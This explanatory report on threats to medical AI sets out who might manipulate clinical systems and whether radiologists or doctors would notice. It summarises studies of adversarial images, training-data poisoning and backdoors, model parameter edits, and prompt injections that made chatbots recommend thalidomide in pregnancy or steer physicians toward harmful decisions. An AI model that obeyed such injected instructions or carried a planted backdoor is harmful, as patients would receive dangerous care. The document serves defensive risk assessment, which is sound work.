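Human review should limit how far an insurer can use its own software to cut costs. American insurers have pledged that a qualified clinician will review every request they deny as medically unnecessary. In a 2025 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, only 24% said appropriately qualified clinicians consistently did these reviews. The respondents have an interest in the answer and cannot observe how insurers review requests. But their belief matters even if it is mistaken, because doctors who think no competent person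 reads their requests have more reason to tailor them to the software.

### The system's own maker: Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made electronic health record software for doctors' practices. The software included clinical decision support alerts that appeared while a doctor was treating a patient. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million over criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

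Practice Fusion admitted that, at the height of the opioid crisis, it had asked a major opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The alert was meant to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. Practice Fusion promoted the deal by promising that the extra prescriptions would bring the company a good return on its investment. The company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

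The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen other deals with drug companies for alerts meant to increase sales. It said that the drug companies could help choose the medical guidelines behind an alert and the criteria that triggered it, and that in some cases they drafted the text the doctor saw. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design. The Justice Department did not estimate how many of these prescriptions the alerts had caused, or how many patients were harmed.

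The opioid deal led to two felony charges against Practice Fusion, one for breaking the law against kickbacks and one for conspiring to do so. It was the first criminal case against a health records vendor. The company accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the case as long as the company meets certain conditions. It paid a fine of about $25.4 million and gave up the nearly $1 million it had received. It also had to publish documents about its conduct and have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before it went live.

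The remaining $118.6 million settled the civil claims, some of which did not involve alerts. The government alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained official certification for its software by hiding that several versions could not export patient data in the required form. The civil claims remain allegations, except for what the company admitted in the criminal case.

An assessor who considered only the software's users would have missed this threat. The doctors wanted sound advice and had no reason to enter false data. Nobody broke into the system, and the alert did what its designers intended. The assessor needed to know who besides its customers paid the vendor, who decided what the alerts recommended, and whether the vendor could change them after the sale. If the certification claim is true, an official certificate would not have helped the assessor much.

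The Justice Department's account describes alerts with set criteria and does not mention machine learning. But a company that sells a language model to doctors could do something similar, such as taking money to put a sponsor's studies first among the documents the model retrieves.

### Drug companies, device companies and researchers

For the opioid company, the alert was marketing that reached doctors as they decided what to prescribe. Device companies have the same motive if software recommends scans or implants that they sell. Both kinds of company also have a strong interest in trial results, but people who don't work for the sponsor can also have a motive to falsify a trial. Weaver (2026), in *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials*, reports the conviction of a doctor and several employees of a research centre for falsifying data in trials of new drug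 treatments. Research centres usually earn money by running trials, so they can profit from false data even if the drug proves useless and the sponsor has wasted its money.

Chang and colleagues are most worried about researchers who collect original datasets or design models that others build on. A dishonest researcher could release a model with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model err when its input contains a particular signal. Many hospitals might then adopt the model without knowing about the flaw.

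The Florida convictions show that people falsify medical research data, but not that anyone has done so to corrupt a model. A model trained on invented trial results would learn from them regardless of why they were invented. This would not count as data poisoning, because nobody intended to corrupt a model, but the company training the model would still need to know where its data came from.

### Patients

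Patients supply more of the input when they get care through apps and online forms. Chang and colleagues suggest that some might mislead a system to commit insurance fraud, obtain sick leave or hide a stigmatized condition. They also cite news reports that simple jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules) could make a medical AI give harmful recommendations about prescriptions. Amerirad and colleagues add that people applying for health insurance may conceal their medical history to get better terms.

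Even a small payment may tempt people to lie. In the experiment *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, researchers offered payment to a nationally representative sample of American adults and measured how many lied about their eligibility for a study. They found substantial lying even at the lowest payment, and no evidence that higher payments increased it. An assessor should therefore not dismiss a motive just because the reward is small.

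But participants in that experiment risked nothing by lying, while a patient who lies to a triage system may get the wrong care. People probably answer more truthfully when their symptoms worry them than when they are filling in a form to get a sick note.

Patients can also act through their doctors. Requests from patients were among the strongest predictors of manipulation in Wynia's survey, so a system that only clinicians use may still receive data that a patient has influenced.

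### Rivals and cloud hosts

A rival may want to copy a product or make it look bad. In the best documented dispute, OpenEvidence, whose AI platform answers doctors' questions about diagnoses and treatments, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports the allegation that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get access, then used dozens of prompt injections to make the system reveal how it worked.

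In June 2025 OpenEvidence made similar allegations against Doximity, another health AI company, saying that its executives and employees had posed as doctors by misusing American health-care providers' identification numbers. Doximity denied the allegations and countersued for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). Doximity then bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped its separate suit against Pathway to pursue those claims against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*).

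OpenEvidence later dropped its claim that Doximity had stolen trade secrets, but kept its claims of computer fraud and breach of contract. In January 2026 a judge allowed both sides' cases to go ahead. They settled in October (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*), before the court had decided whether the attacks took place. The dispute is therefore evidence that companies fear this kind of espionage and think it plausible enough to sue over, but not that it happened.

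Chang and colleagues also suggest that rivals might try to disable or degrade a competitor's system to discredit it, but they give no example. Nor do they give examples of attacks by cloud companies, which many hospitals pay to run their models. Security researchers usually assume that such a host is "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the model correctly but tries to learn from the patient data. This assumption is convenient for research, but it is not evidence of how real companies behave.

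### Criminals and states

Most criminals want money, and they have easier ways to get it from a hospital than changing a diagnosis. Chang and colleagues describe how criminals use known flaws in outdated operating systems and in the archives that store medical scans to install ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays. In Illinois, malware kept hospitals from submitting claims to Medicaid. An attack like this can disable an AI system along with everything else on the network, even if the attackers do not know the system exists.

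Criminals have more reason to target the AI itself when it can act on its own. If a medical agent can send records or order drugs, criminals could profit by planting a prompt injection in a document it reads.

States are more likely to be interested in particular patients. Chang and colleagues mention Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, who reportedly had the wireless function of his pacemaker disabled in case terrorists interfered with it. This was only a precaution, and not one against a state, so it is weak evidence of what states have done. An assessor at a hospital that treats politicians or soldiers should still take sabotage and espionage seriously, whereas a small dermatology practice can probably cover both in a line.

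The precedents in the table vary a great deal in strength, and few of them involve AI.

| Actor | Main motives | Typical target | Best documented precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and hospitals | Gain, helping a patient, saving work, escaping blame | Payers' claims and authorisation software | 39% of surveyed US physicians admitted using tactics to get care covered |
| Payers | Gain | Their own authorisation models | Medical societies accused an HMO of using flawed reimbursement data |
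| Drug and device companies | Gain | Clinical decision support, trial results | An opioid company paid for an alert in Practice Fusion's software |
| Patients | Gain, avoiding stigma | Triage forms, insurance applications, chatbots | People lied about study eligibility for small payments in an experiment |
| Researchers | Gain | Trial data, shared datasets and models | Courts convicted a Florida doctor and research staff of falsifying trial data |
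| Software vendors | Gain | The advice that their own product gives | Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks |
| Cloud hosts | Gain, espionage | Patient data | None; researchers assume the threat |
| Rivals | Espionage, sabotage | A model's instructions and design | OpenEvidence's allegations against Pathway and Doximity, which no court decided |
| Criminals | Gain | Hospital networks, and agents that can act | Malware stopped Illinois hospitals from submitting claims |
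| States | Sabotage, espionage | Devices and records of prominent patients | None; the precaution with Cheney's pacemaker concerned terrorists |

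## What could each of them do?

Someone with a motive to attack a system is a threat only if they can act on it. The dermatologist who bills for removing moles can alter a photograph but cannot retrain the insurer's classifier. An engineer at the company that built the classifier could do that, but never handles the photograph. An assessor can compare such people on four points: what they can access, what they know about the model, how skilled they are and how much time they have. Together these determine exploitability, or how easily someone can use a weakness.

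Access usually matters most, because it is easier to hire skill than to get into a hospital's systems. Some people can change a trained model's inputs, its training data, or the model itself. Others can only see its outputs or write a document it will later read. Chang and colleagues count seeing a model's explanations as a separate form of access, because an attacker who learns why the model chose a label can use that in the next attempt.

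An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its design, its defences and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). An attacker with grey-box access has partial knowledge, such as the type of model or how it prepares images. An attacker with black-box access can only watch how the model behaves. Researchers use "black-box" loosely. Bortsova and colleagues call all their attackers black-box, although some of them know the target's design and have the images it learned from. Chang and colleagues would class those attackers as grey-box. An assessor who reads that a black-box attack succeeded should check what the attacker knew.

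The table lists the access each kind of attack needs. These requirements mostly follow Chang and colleagues, and the last column is a synthesis.

| Attack | Access it needs | Who often has it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Control over data entering the finished model | Clinicians, patients, trial sites, anyone controlling a connected device |
| Data poisoning | A way to add or change training examples | Staff who record or label data, researchers, vendors |
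| Changing the model | Control over its parameters or settings | Vendors, cloud hosts, payers that run their own models |
| Direct prompt injection | A way to type into the conversation or alter it | Users, and whoever controls the software in between |
| Planted prompt injection | A way to write something the model will read | Authors of web pages, letters and clinical notes |
| Data theft by querying | Repeated questions and sight of the answers | Any user, including a rival posing as one |
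| Overloading the system | Repeated or very demanding requests | Any user |

A patient who types into a symptom checker can submit adversarial inputs, attempt direct prompt injection, try to steal data or try to overload the system, but cannot poison the model unless the company trains on its users' conversations. A cloud host can attempt almost everything in the table.

### What health workers think is feasible

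Chang and colleagues surveyed 106 American health practitioners to find out whether the attackers that security researchers imagine seem realistic to them. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and the survey took about 15 minutes. Nurses were the largest group (24.5%), followed by pharmacists and managers (15.1% each), therapists (13.2%) and doctors (12.3%). About 40% had worked in health care for more than ten years.

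The respondents first rated eight scenarios from 1 (extremely unrealistic) to 7 (extremely realistic). Four stood out as especially plausible: cloud companies looking at confidential patient data, insurers and other outside organisations manipulating predictions, rivals attacking a system to discredit its maker, and criminals disrupting systems with malware. The other four were patients faking positive results, patients faking negative ones, practitioners billing for services they never provided, and researchers corrupting trials. This is odd, because courts have convicted people of billing fraud and of falsifying trials, whereas only malware has a firm precedent among the four scenarios that stood out.

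Respondents then rated how feasible it would be for each kind of person, acting alone, to gain each of five capabilities. The scale ran from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible).

| Actor | Alter training data | Reach the model's internals | Alter inputs | Obtain outputs | See explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.19 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 4.93 | 3.90 |
| Practitioner | 4.78 | 3.25 | 4.58 | 5.65 | 5.09 |
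| Cloud company | 4.92 | 4.69 | 4.53 | 4.75 | 4.82 |
| Health care organisation | 4.16 | 3.59 | 4.01 | 5.02 | 4.69 |
| Researcher | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.34 | 5.13 | 5.18 |
| Rival company | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.44 | 4.09 |
| Criminal | 5.14 | 4.94 | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.88 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that assessors should pay more attention to people who already have access to systems, data or infrastructure. The advice is sensible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it because they record perceptions, and only one respondent (0.9%) worked as an IT administrator. A nurse knows who can edit a patient's chart but has little reason to know who can change a model's parameters.

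Some of the ratings are hard to believe. A cloud company that runs a model normally holds its parameters, yet respondents rated criminals, who would have to break in, as more likely to access them. They also rated researchers, who often assemble the training data, as less able than practitioners to alter it. The ratings may partly reflect how dangerous each group sounds. Because they are averages, they also do not show how much respondents disagreed.

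The low rating for patients (2.40) is the most misleading one for newer systems. Most respondents knew AI from electronic record features (64.2%) or administrative software (47.2%), where staff enter most of the data. Patients write the input to a chatbot themselves, so the rating does not apply there.

Such a patient may need very little skill to mislead the chatbot. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the New York health system's chief AI officer warns that one misleading phrase can produce a confident but entirely wrong answer.

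Neither the survey nor Chang and colleagues' list of attackers included the company that makes the software, though a vendor such as Practice Fusion has more access to its own product than anyone in the table.

The 4.58 for practitioners altering inputs may be the most credible figure, because many respondents were judging their own jobs. It is also consistent with the physician surveys, in which many doctors admitted to shaping what insurers read.

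### Altering images without seeing the model

Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attack on an image classifier can require very little access. They built three classifiers from public data: one for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye, one for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in skin images. They attacked each with full knowledge of the model and again without access to it, and both approaches were highly successful. The attackers only had to submit an image and did not need to break into the computers that ran the model.

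The team argued that medicine makes such attacks easier in two ways. Clinics take images in standard positions with standard exposure, so an alteration does not have to work under different lighting and angles, as it would on a road sign. Developers also tend to adapt the same few ready-made networks, so an attacker can build a substitute model for the same task, find alterations that fool it, and expect many of them to fool the target too.

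But the attackers without access had a large advantage. Bortsova and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies of this kind, including Finlayson's, let the attacker train a substitute model on the same data as the target. An outsider could not do that if a hospital had trained its model on private records.

They therefore tested what happens when the attacker lacks the target's data, its design or both. They used 88,702 photographs of the eye, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images from lymph-node slides. Their attackers could make only subtle changes to an image and could not send test images to the target. They counted any wrong answer from the target as a successful attack.

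The results in the table are AUCs (areas under the curve). An AUC is the chance that a model scores a diseased image higher than a healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so a result below 0.5 means the attack has made the model worse than guessing.

| What the attacker's substitute shared with the target | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
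| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as much different data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Attackers who knew less clearly made weaker attacks. An attacker who had neither the design nor the data, and only half as many images to learn from, hardly harmed the eye model.

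But those models had all started from scratch. Many developers of medical models begin with a network already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs. When the target and the substitute both began that way and shared a design and data, the eye model's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning it ranked almost every diseased eye below every healthy one. When their designs differed, the AUC still fell to 0.24.

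Private data did not always protect such a model. The team trained eye models on about a twentieth of the full collection, using images that the attacker did not have. The AUC of a model pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the attacker used a substitute of the same design, and to 0.45 when the substitute had a different design. The equivalent lymph-node model fell only from 0.79 to 0.73 at worst. An eye model trained from scratch on the same small set resisted the attack almost completely, but its AUC was only 0.61 before the attack, so it would have been of little use to a clinic.

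Some of these conditions favoured the attacker, because even the "different" data came from the same collection as the target's. Another hospital's cameras and patients would probably differ more. Others made the attack harder than it might be in practice. A dermatologist who submits claims every week and sees which ones the insurer pays gradually learns about the model, whereas Bortsova's attackers learned nothing from the target. An assessor should therefore ask the vendor which standard network and public data the model relies on, and ask the institution how much feedback users get.

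Full knowledge of the model makes an attack much easier. Chang and colleagues attacked a medical model that answers questions about scans. They asked it 900 questions about images with changes too small to see. Its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 41.7% on MRI scans, from 72.7% to 32.7% on CT scans and from 70.0% to 16.7% on X-rays.

An attacker can have white-box access without being an insider. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, note that privacy rules often lead health care organisations to run openly available models on their own computers. Anyone else can download the same model and study it. If the hospital has trained its copy further, an outsider knows less about it, but still a good deal.

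### Corrupting the training data

Data poisoning requires access at an earlier stage, but perhaps not much of it. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 corrupted examples can compromise a health care model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They argue that an attack's success depends on the number of corrupted examples, not their share of the data. A model goes through its training data several times, so 250 corrupted examples may influence it 750 to 1,250 times, regardless of how much clean data there is. If they are right, a hospital cannot protect a model just by adding more clean data.

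The figure comes from laboratory experiments, and the core studies cited for it tested general-purpose models rather than medical ones. For example, Abtahi and colleagues list one set of results under clinical documentation and diagnosis, although the experiments used standard language datasets. The largest language models in the studies had 13 billion parameters, while health care increasingly uses models with more than 100 billion. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that the finding still needs to be tested on models of that size.

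The success rate also counts only inputs that contain a trigger, the signal that sets off the hidden error. An attacker who chooses an artificial trigger also needs access to inputs, to add the trigger to the patient's data later. An attacker who wants the model to fail a whole group of patients can avoid this step by using a trait those patients already share as the trigger.

Abtahi and colleagues then constructed eight attack scenarios. All eight are hypothetical, and none describes a documented incident. They expressed medium confidence in five of them:

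- An insider with access to a hospital's image archive makes a pneumonia detector miss the disease in certain groups.
- Someone who rates a clinical language model's answers biases its drug recommendations.
- An insider gives false feedback to software that schedules operating rooms, so that it favours certain surgeons.
- One hospital corrupts a cancer classifier that many hospitals are training together.
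- A vendor's employee, a competitor or a state corrupts a base model that 50 to 200 institutions go on to use.

They had low confidence in the other three. In two, an insider alters old records so that a model unfairly allocates organs or, in a crisis, ventilators. In the third, an organiser recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms, and AI note-taking software enters their stories in the records used to train later models. They estimated the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. That would cover only a payment of $100 to $400 to each participant, so it seems to leave out the cost of the appointments and of organising hundreds of people for more than a year.

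The scenarios are more useful for showing who has access than for predicting attacks. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and people who maintain records can all add to training data as part of their normal work. Abtahi and colleagues say these insiders would need little technical skill, which is harder to accept because their own pneumonia scenario depends on carefully crafted images. The insider also needs the vendor to train on the hospital's data. If the vendor never does, a technician can alter a patient's scan but cannot poison the model with it.

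The evidence on medical text uses a different measure, the share of training tokens (words or parts of words) that are misinformation. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model became more likely to write harmful medical text when that share was 0.001%. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, far more text than a few hundred short examples. An assessor therefore needs the number of tokens as well as the percentage to estimate how much work an attack would take.

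### Changing the model or extracting its data

Someone who controls a model can insert false medical facts by changing its parameters, without corrupting its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's parameters was enough to do this, which the researchers confirmed with 1,025 false medical statements. The model performed as well as before on other medical tasks.

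Few people can do this to a hospital's working model. The vendor and the cloud host can, and so can an intruder who gets far enough into their systems. Goh and colleagues describe an easier route, in which an attacker alters an open model and publishes it for others to download. This attacker needs no access to any hospital, but has little control over which hospitals use the model.

Chang and colleagues also tested how much patient data a host could extract. They simulated federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging their records, and gave the attacker control of the central server. The attacker recovered 308 of 400 chest X-rays from one hospital in the first experiment and 239 of 400 brain scans in the second.

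The attack worked under fairly specific conditions: only five hospitals took part, the server saw each hospital's updates separately, and the attacker could make small changes to the shared model. This host did more than observe, because it tampered with the training to see the data. An assessor who assumes a cloud company will only observe should check whether the contract and technical design prevent it from doing more.

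### Injecting instructions into a language model

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and three commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran each three times per model with an injected instruction and three times without. They counted an attack as successful if the model recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment at the main decision point.

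The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an attack, the models made the same kind of recommendation in only 4 of 108. The first two models failed every time, while Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36 conversations. The bad advice persisted at the follow-up question in 69.4% of the attacked conversations.

Attacks succeeded about as often in the most dangerous scenarios as in the rest. In one of these scenarios, only Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The paper reports success in 33 of 36 conversations at this level of harm, but five scenarios with nine attacks each make 45 conversations, and its account of the refusals implies 42 successes. The difference is small (91.7% against 93.3%) and does not affect the total.

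In October 2025 the team repeated the thalidomide test on three stronger models with a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe recommendation in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Fifteen attempts in one scenario are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the weakness was not confined to small, cheap models. Companies update their models often, so an assessor should test the version the hospital will use.

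These attackers had more access than someone who types into the chatbot or publishes a misleading web page. Their software changed the patient's message on its way to the model, as a malicious browser extension might. Lee and colleagues write that prompt injection requires no privileged access. That may be true of instructions planted in documents, but in their own experiments they assumed the attacker controlled something between the patient and the model. The attacker who altered glucose readings on their way to a phone was in a similar position.

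This narrows the possible attackers to whoever makes or hijacks the app, the browser extension or the service that connects them. Some would have an obvious motive, since a supplement seller might pay for an attack that promotes its products. In five of the 12 scenarios, the attack promoted red ginseng, a herbal product, to people with conditions such as diabetes and cancer, and it succeeded in all 45 conversations.

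A planted injection requires less access, since the attacker only has to write something that the model will read. Chang and colleagues tested this on medical agents, using 300 tasks and the simulated records of 100 patients. They put false instructions to order a medicine into the data the agent received from the records system. The effect varied with the model and with how the instructions were presented. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano performed much worse under attack, while GPT-5-mini was less affected. GPT-5.1 resisted a fake clinical alert better than a message that claimed to come from a doctor.

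In a real hospital, the false instruction might arrive in an imported note or referral letter, so staff at another clinic could plant one without an account at the hospital. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, a study of models that read both images and text, describes how an attacker can hide an instruction in either. Goh and colleagues report that such instructions significantly reduced the models' accuracy at detecting malignant lesions.

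### Skill, time and accomplices

The skill an attack requires ranges from almost none to that of a career researcher. A doctor needs no technical knowledge to find the word that gets a scan approved. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) notes that people on sites such as Reddit have developed prompts that get around models' safeguards, and a patient could copy one. Building a substitute for an image classifier requires suitable data and some training in machine learning, although AI agents that can run security tests may reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

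Judgements about skill also go out of date. In 2021 Bortsova and colleagues considered invisible noise a more likely attack than adding or removing signs of disease, because realistic edits were hard to control and required large training datasets. Image generators have improved much since, so an assessor should not rely on that ranking.

Insiders have an advantage in attacks that take time, such as poisoning a model. The attacker must act before the model's next round of training and then wait for the new version to go into use. A technician can add a few images a week for months, but an intruder would have to stay undetected for that long to do the same. Altering a photograph or a chatbot message takes effect at once, so even brief access may be enough.

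Chang and colleagues asked about each actor alone, but they warn that attackers may expand what they know and can do by working together. In the Practice Fusion case, the opioid company had the motive and the software maker had the access, so an assessor who rated each of them separately could have dismissed both.

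## Would anyone notice?

People with the motive, access and skill to manipulate a system may still hold back if they expect to be caught. The dermatologist who bills for removing moles would risk losing a medical licence, and perhaps going to prison, for the fee from one procedure. If the insurer seldom looks at the photographs, that risk is small. The chance of detection therefore strongly affects whether an incentive leads to an attack, and an assessor later has to weigh it against what the attacker expects to gain.

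Detection is useful even when it does not deter people. A doctor who thinks it right to reword a record for a patient's sake may carry on despite the risk of being caught, but an insurer that notices after ten cases loses less than one that notices after a thousand. It is hard to predict how long data poisoning would go unnoticed. Abtahi and colleagues judge that it could stay hidden for months, but they did not measure this.

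### Why manipulation can go unnoticed

Manipulation can escape notice because nobody can see the change, because the change has an innocent explanation, or because experts disagree about the right answer.

Adversarial noise is the usual example of a change that nobody can see, but a reviewer may still notice its effect. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that the model's answer no longer matches what the picture shows, so a specialist who sees both can object. The attack is therefore least likely to be noticed where nobody compares the two, for example at an insurer that pays automatically on a malignant label. Attacks on chatbots can also go unnoticed. Many chatbots add a company's own instructions to whatever the user types, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*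 notes that users cannot see these instructions, so they cannot tell if an attacker has changed them.

Other changes are visible but look innocent. A dermatologist can photograph a mole from several angles and send only the picture most likely to be labeled malignant. *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* warns that rotating a scan may be enough to fool a model, and few reviewers would question a slightly tilted picture. Some tricks would raise questions if a technician found them. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) describes a hypothetical eye doctor who puts a specially designed pattern on the camera lens so that another company's software labels every patient as diseased.

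Manipulation is even harder to notice in words and billing codes. Every code on a claim can be true, as with the Endocrine Society's advice, in which case an auditor who checks each code against the patient's record will find nothing wrong. The manipulator differs from an honest colleague only in why they chose those codes, and a single claim does not reveal that.

An attacker who alters only borderline cases, such as the dermatologist's borderline moles, is harder to detect because experts disagree about those cases. Finlayson and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, since a classifier is also likely to be most useful in borderline cases. An institution may therefore be least likely to notice an attack in the cases for which it bought the system.

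### Can radiologists spot an altered scan?

Most of the evidence on how often experts catch manipulation comes from radiology. For *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. It uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network is trained to make fake images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, can't distinguish from real ones. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the team had altered 60 of them.

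The radiologists found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours. They found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the team had removed every tumour. The paper gives overall success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it, though the second is higher than these counts imply. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where a tumour had been.

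The team then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, half of them altered. With this warning, adding cancer still worked 70% of the time and removing it 90%, according to the results section, though the introduction gives 60% and 87%. By either set of figures, the warning helped much more against added tumours, probably because a radiologist can examine a suspicious lump but not one that has been removed. The three radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 places where the team had removed a tumour, and wrongly suspected 5 of 23 untouched places.

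Cruder forgeries are easier to catch. When the team pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar study on mammograms and paid more attention to false alarms. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women to build a model that detects breast cancer, along with GANs that add cancerous tissue to an image or remove it. The alterations changed the model's answer in 251 of the 363 cases it had got right (69.1%). Removing cancer changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and adding it did so in 209 of 319. As with the false glucose readings, a more robust model would not help much, so the hospital would depend on someone noticing the alteration.

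Five breast-imaging specialists judged whether each of 436 images was real or fake. After studying 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, they judged 440 new images. Half the images in each test were fake.

| Reader's experience | Fakes caught before training | Fakes caught after | Real images accepted before training | Real images accepted after |
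|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training helped two readers catch more fakes but made the least experienced reader worse at it. After training, one of the two who improved also rejected about half of the genuine mammograms, which is too many for clinical use.

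These readers had an advantage over a working radiologist because they knew they were looking for fakes. But they saw the images at reduced resolution and without the patient's history or earlier mammograms, which might have exposed a fake.

### Synthetic X-rays and false alarms

Anyone can now create an X-ray by typing a description into a general-purpose image generator. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays. Half were genuine, and the rest came from ChatGPT or RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator that Stanford researchers developed.

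The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the images in the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% said they had seen AI-generated images. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, reports that this was seven of the 17 radiologists, so an assessor cannot use it as the chance of catching a single fake. Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they judged 74.8% of the ChatGPT set and 70% of the RoentGen set correctly. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference.

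The fakes in that study often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones and symmetrical lungs. Newer generators may leave fewer such clues. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent models from OpenAI and Google, and four radiologists caught only 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays. They caught 56.1% of those made from text alone, but 34.0% of those made from text and a real, normal X-ray. Someone faking an illness for an insurance claim could start from their own X-ray, so the lower figure is the better guide to that threat.

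Comparison helped the radiologists spot fakes. When they looked again at each fake of the second kind that they had missed, beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease, they picked out the fake about 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An insurer rarely has a matching X-ray for comparison, though a patient's earlier X-rays might serve.

Wang and colleagues' readers also called 7.6% of the genuine X-rays fake. False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because 80% of the images in the study were fake, whereas an insurer might receive one fake in a thousand. Among 100,000 X-rays, readers with the same error rates would catch 45 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 7,600 genuine images, or roughly 170 for every fake they caught.

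False alarms were even more common in some other studies. In *PanoDiff-SR* (2025), a study of dental X-rays, readers judged 38.9% of the real images to be synthetic. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists recognised 19.3% of synthetic MRI scans but also called 16.7% of the real ones fake, so they could barely tell the two apart. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists mistook real X-rays for synthetic ones when the images showed pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips. If an insurer rejected every suspicious-looking image, patients with implants might suffer most.

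### Would doctors notice a manipulated chatbot?

A doctor who reviews a model's advice is often the main safeguard against a bad recommendation, but a manipulated chatbot can influence the doctor's judgement. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested this in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (released October 2026). They asked 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions), to make decisions about anonymised cases in that field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

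At the 2,485 decision points the team had targeted, the hostile instructions raised the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 49% and cut the share of correct ones from 83% to 25%. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. At least one harmful decision was made by 190 physicians with the hostile version, compared with 21 with the helpful version.

Of those 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the hostile chatbot, and only two reported suspecting that it was systematically steering them. Language models make ordinary mistakes often enough that a doctor who sees a strange answer can explain it as one.

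The physicians made their decisions from case records. On a real ward, a colleague's doubts or a worsening patient might have made them reconsider. The attacker also controlled the chatbot's instructions, which a vendor or cloud host could normally do but a patient could not. The result therefore matters most for threats like the Practice Fusion deal, where the software's maker wants to influence the doctor.

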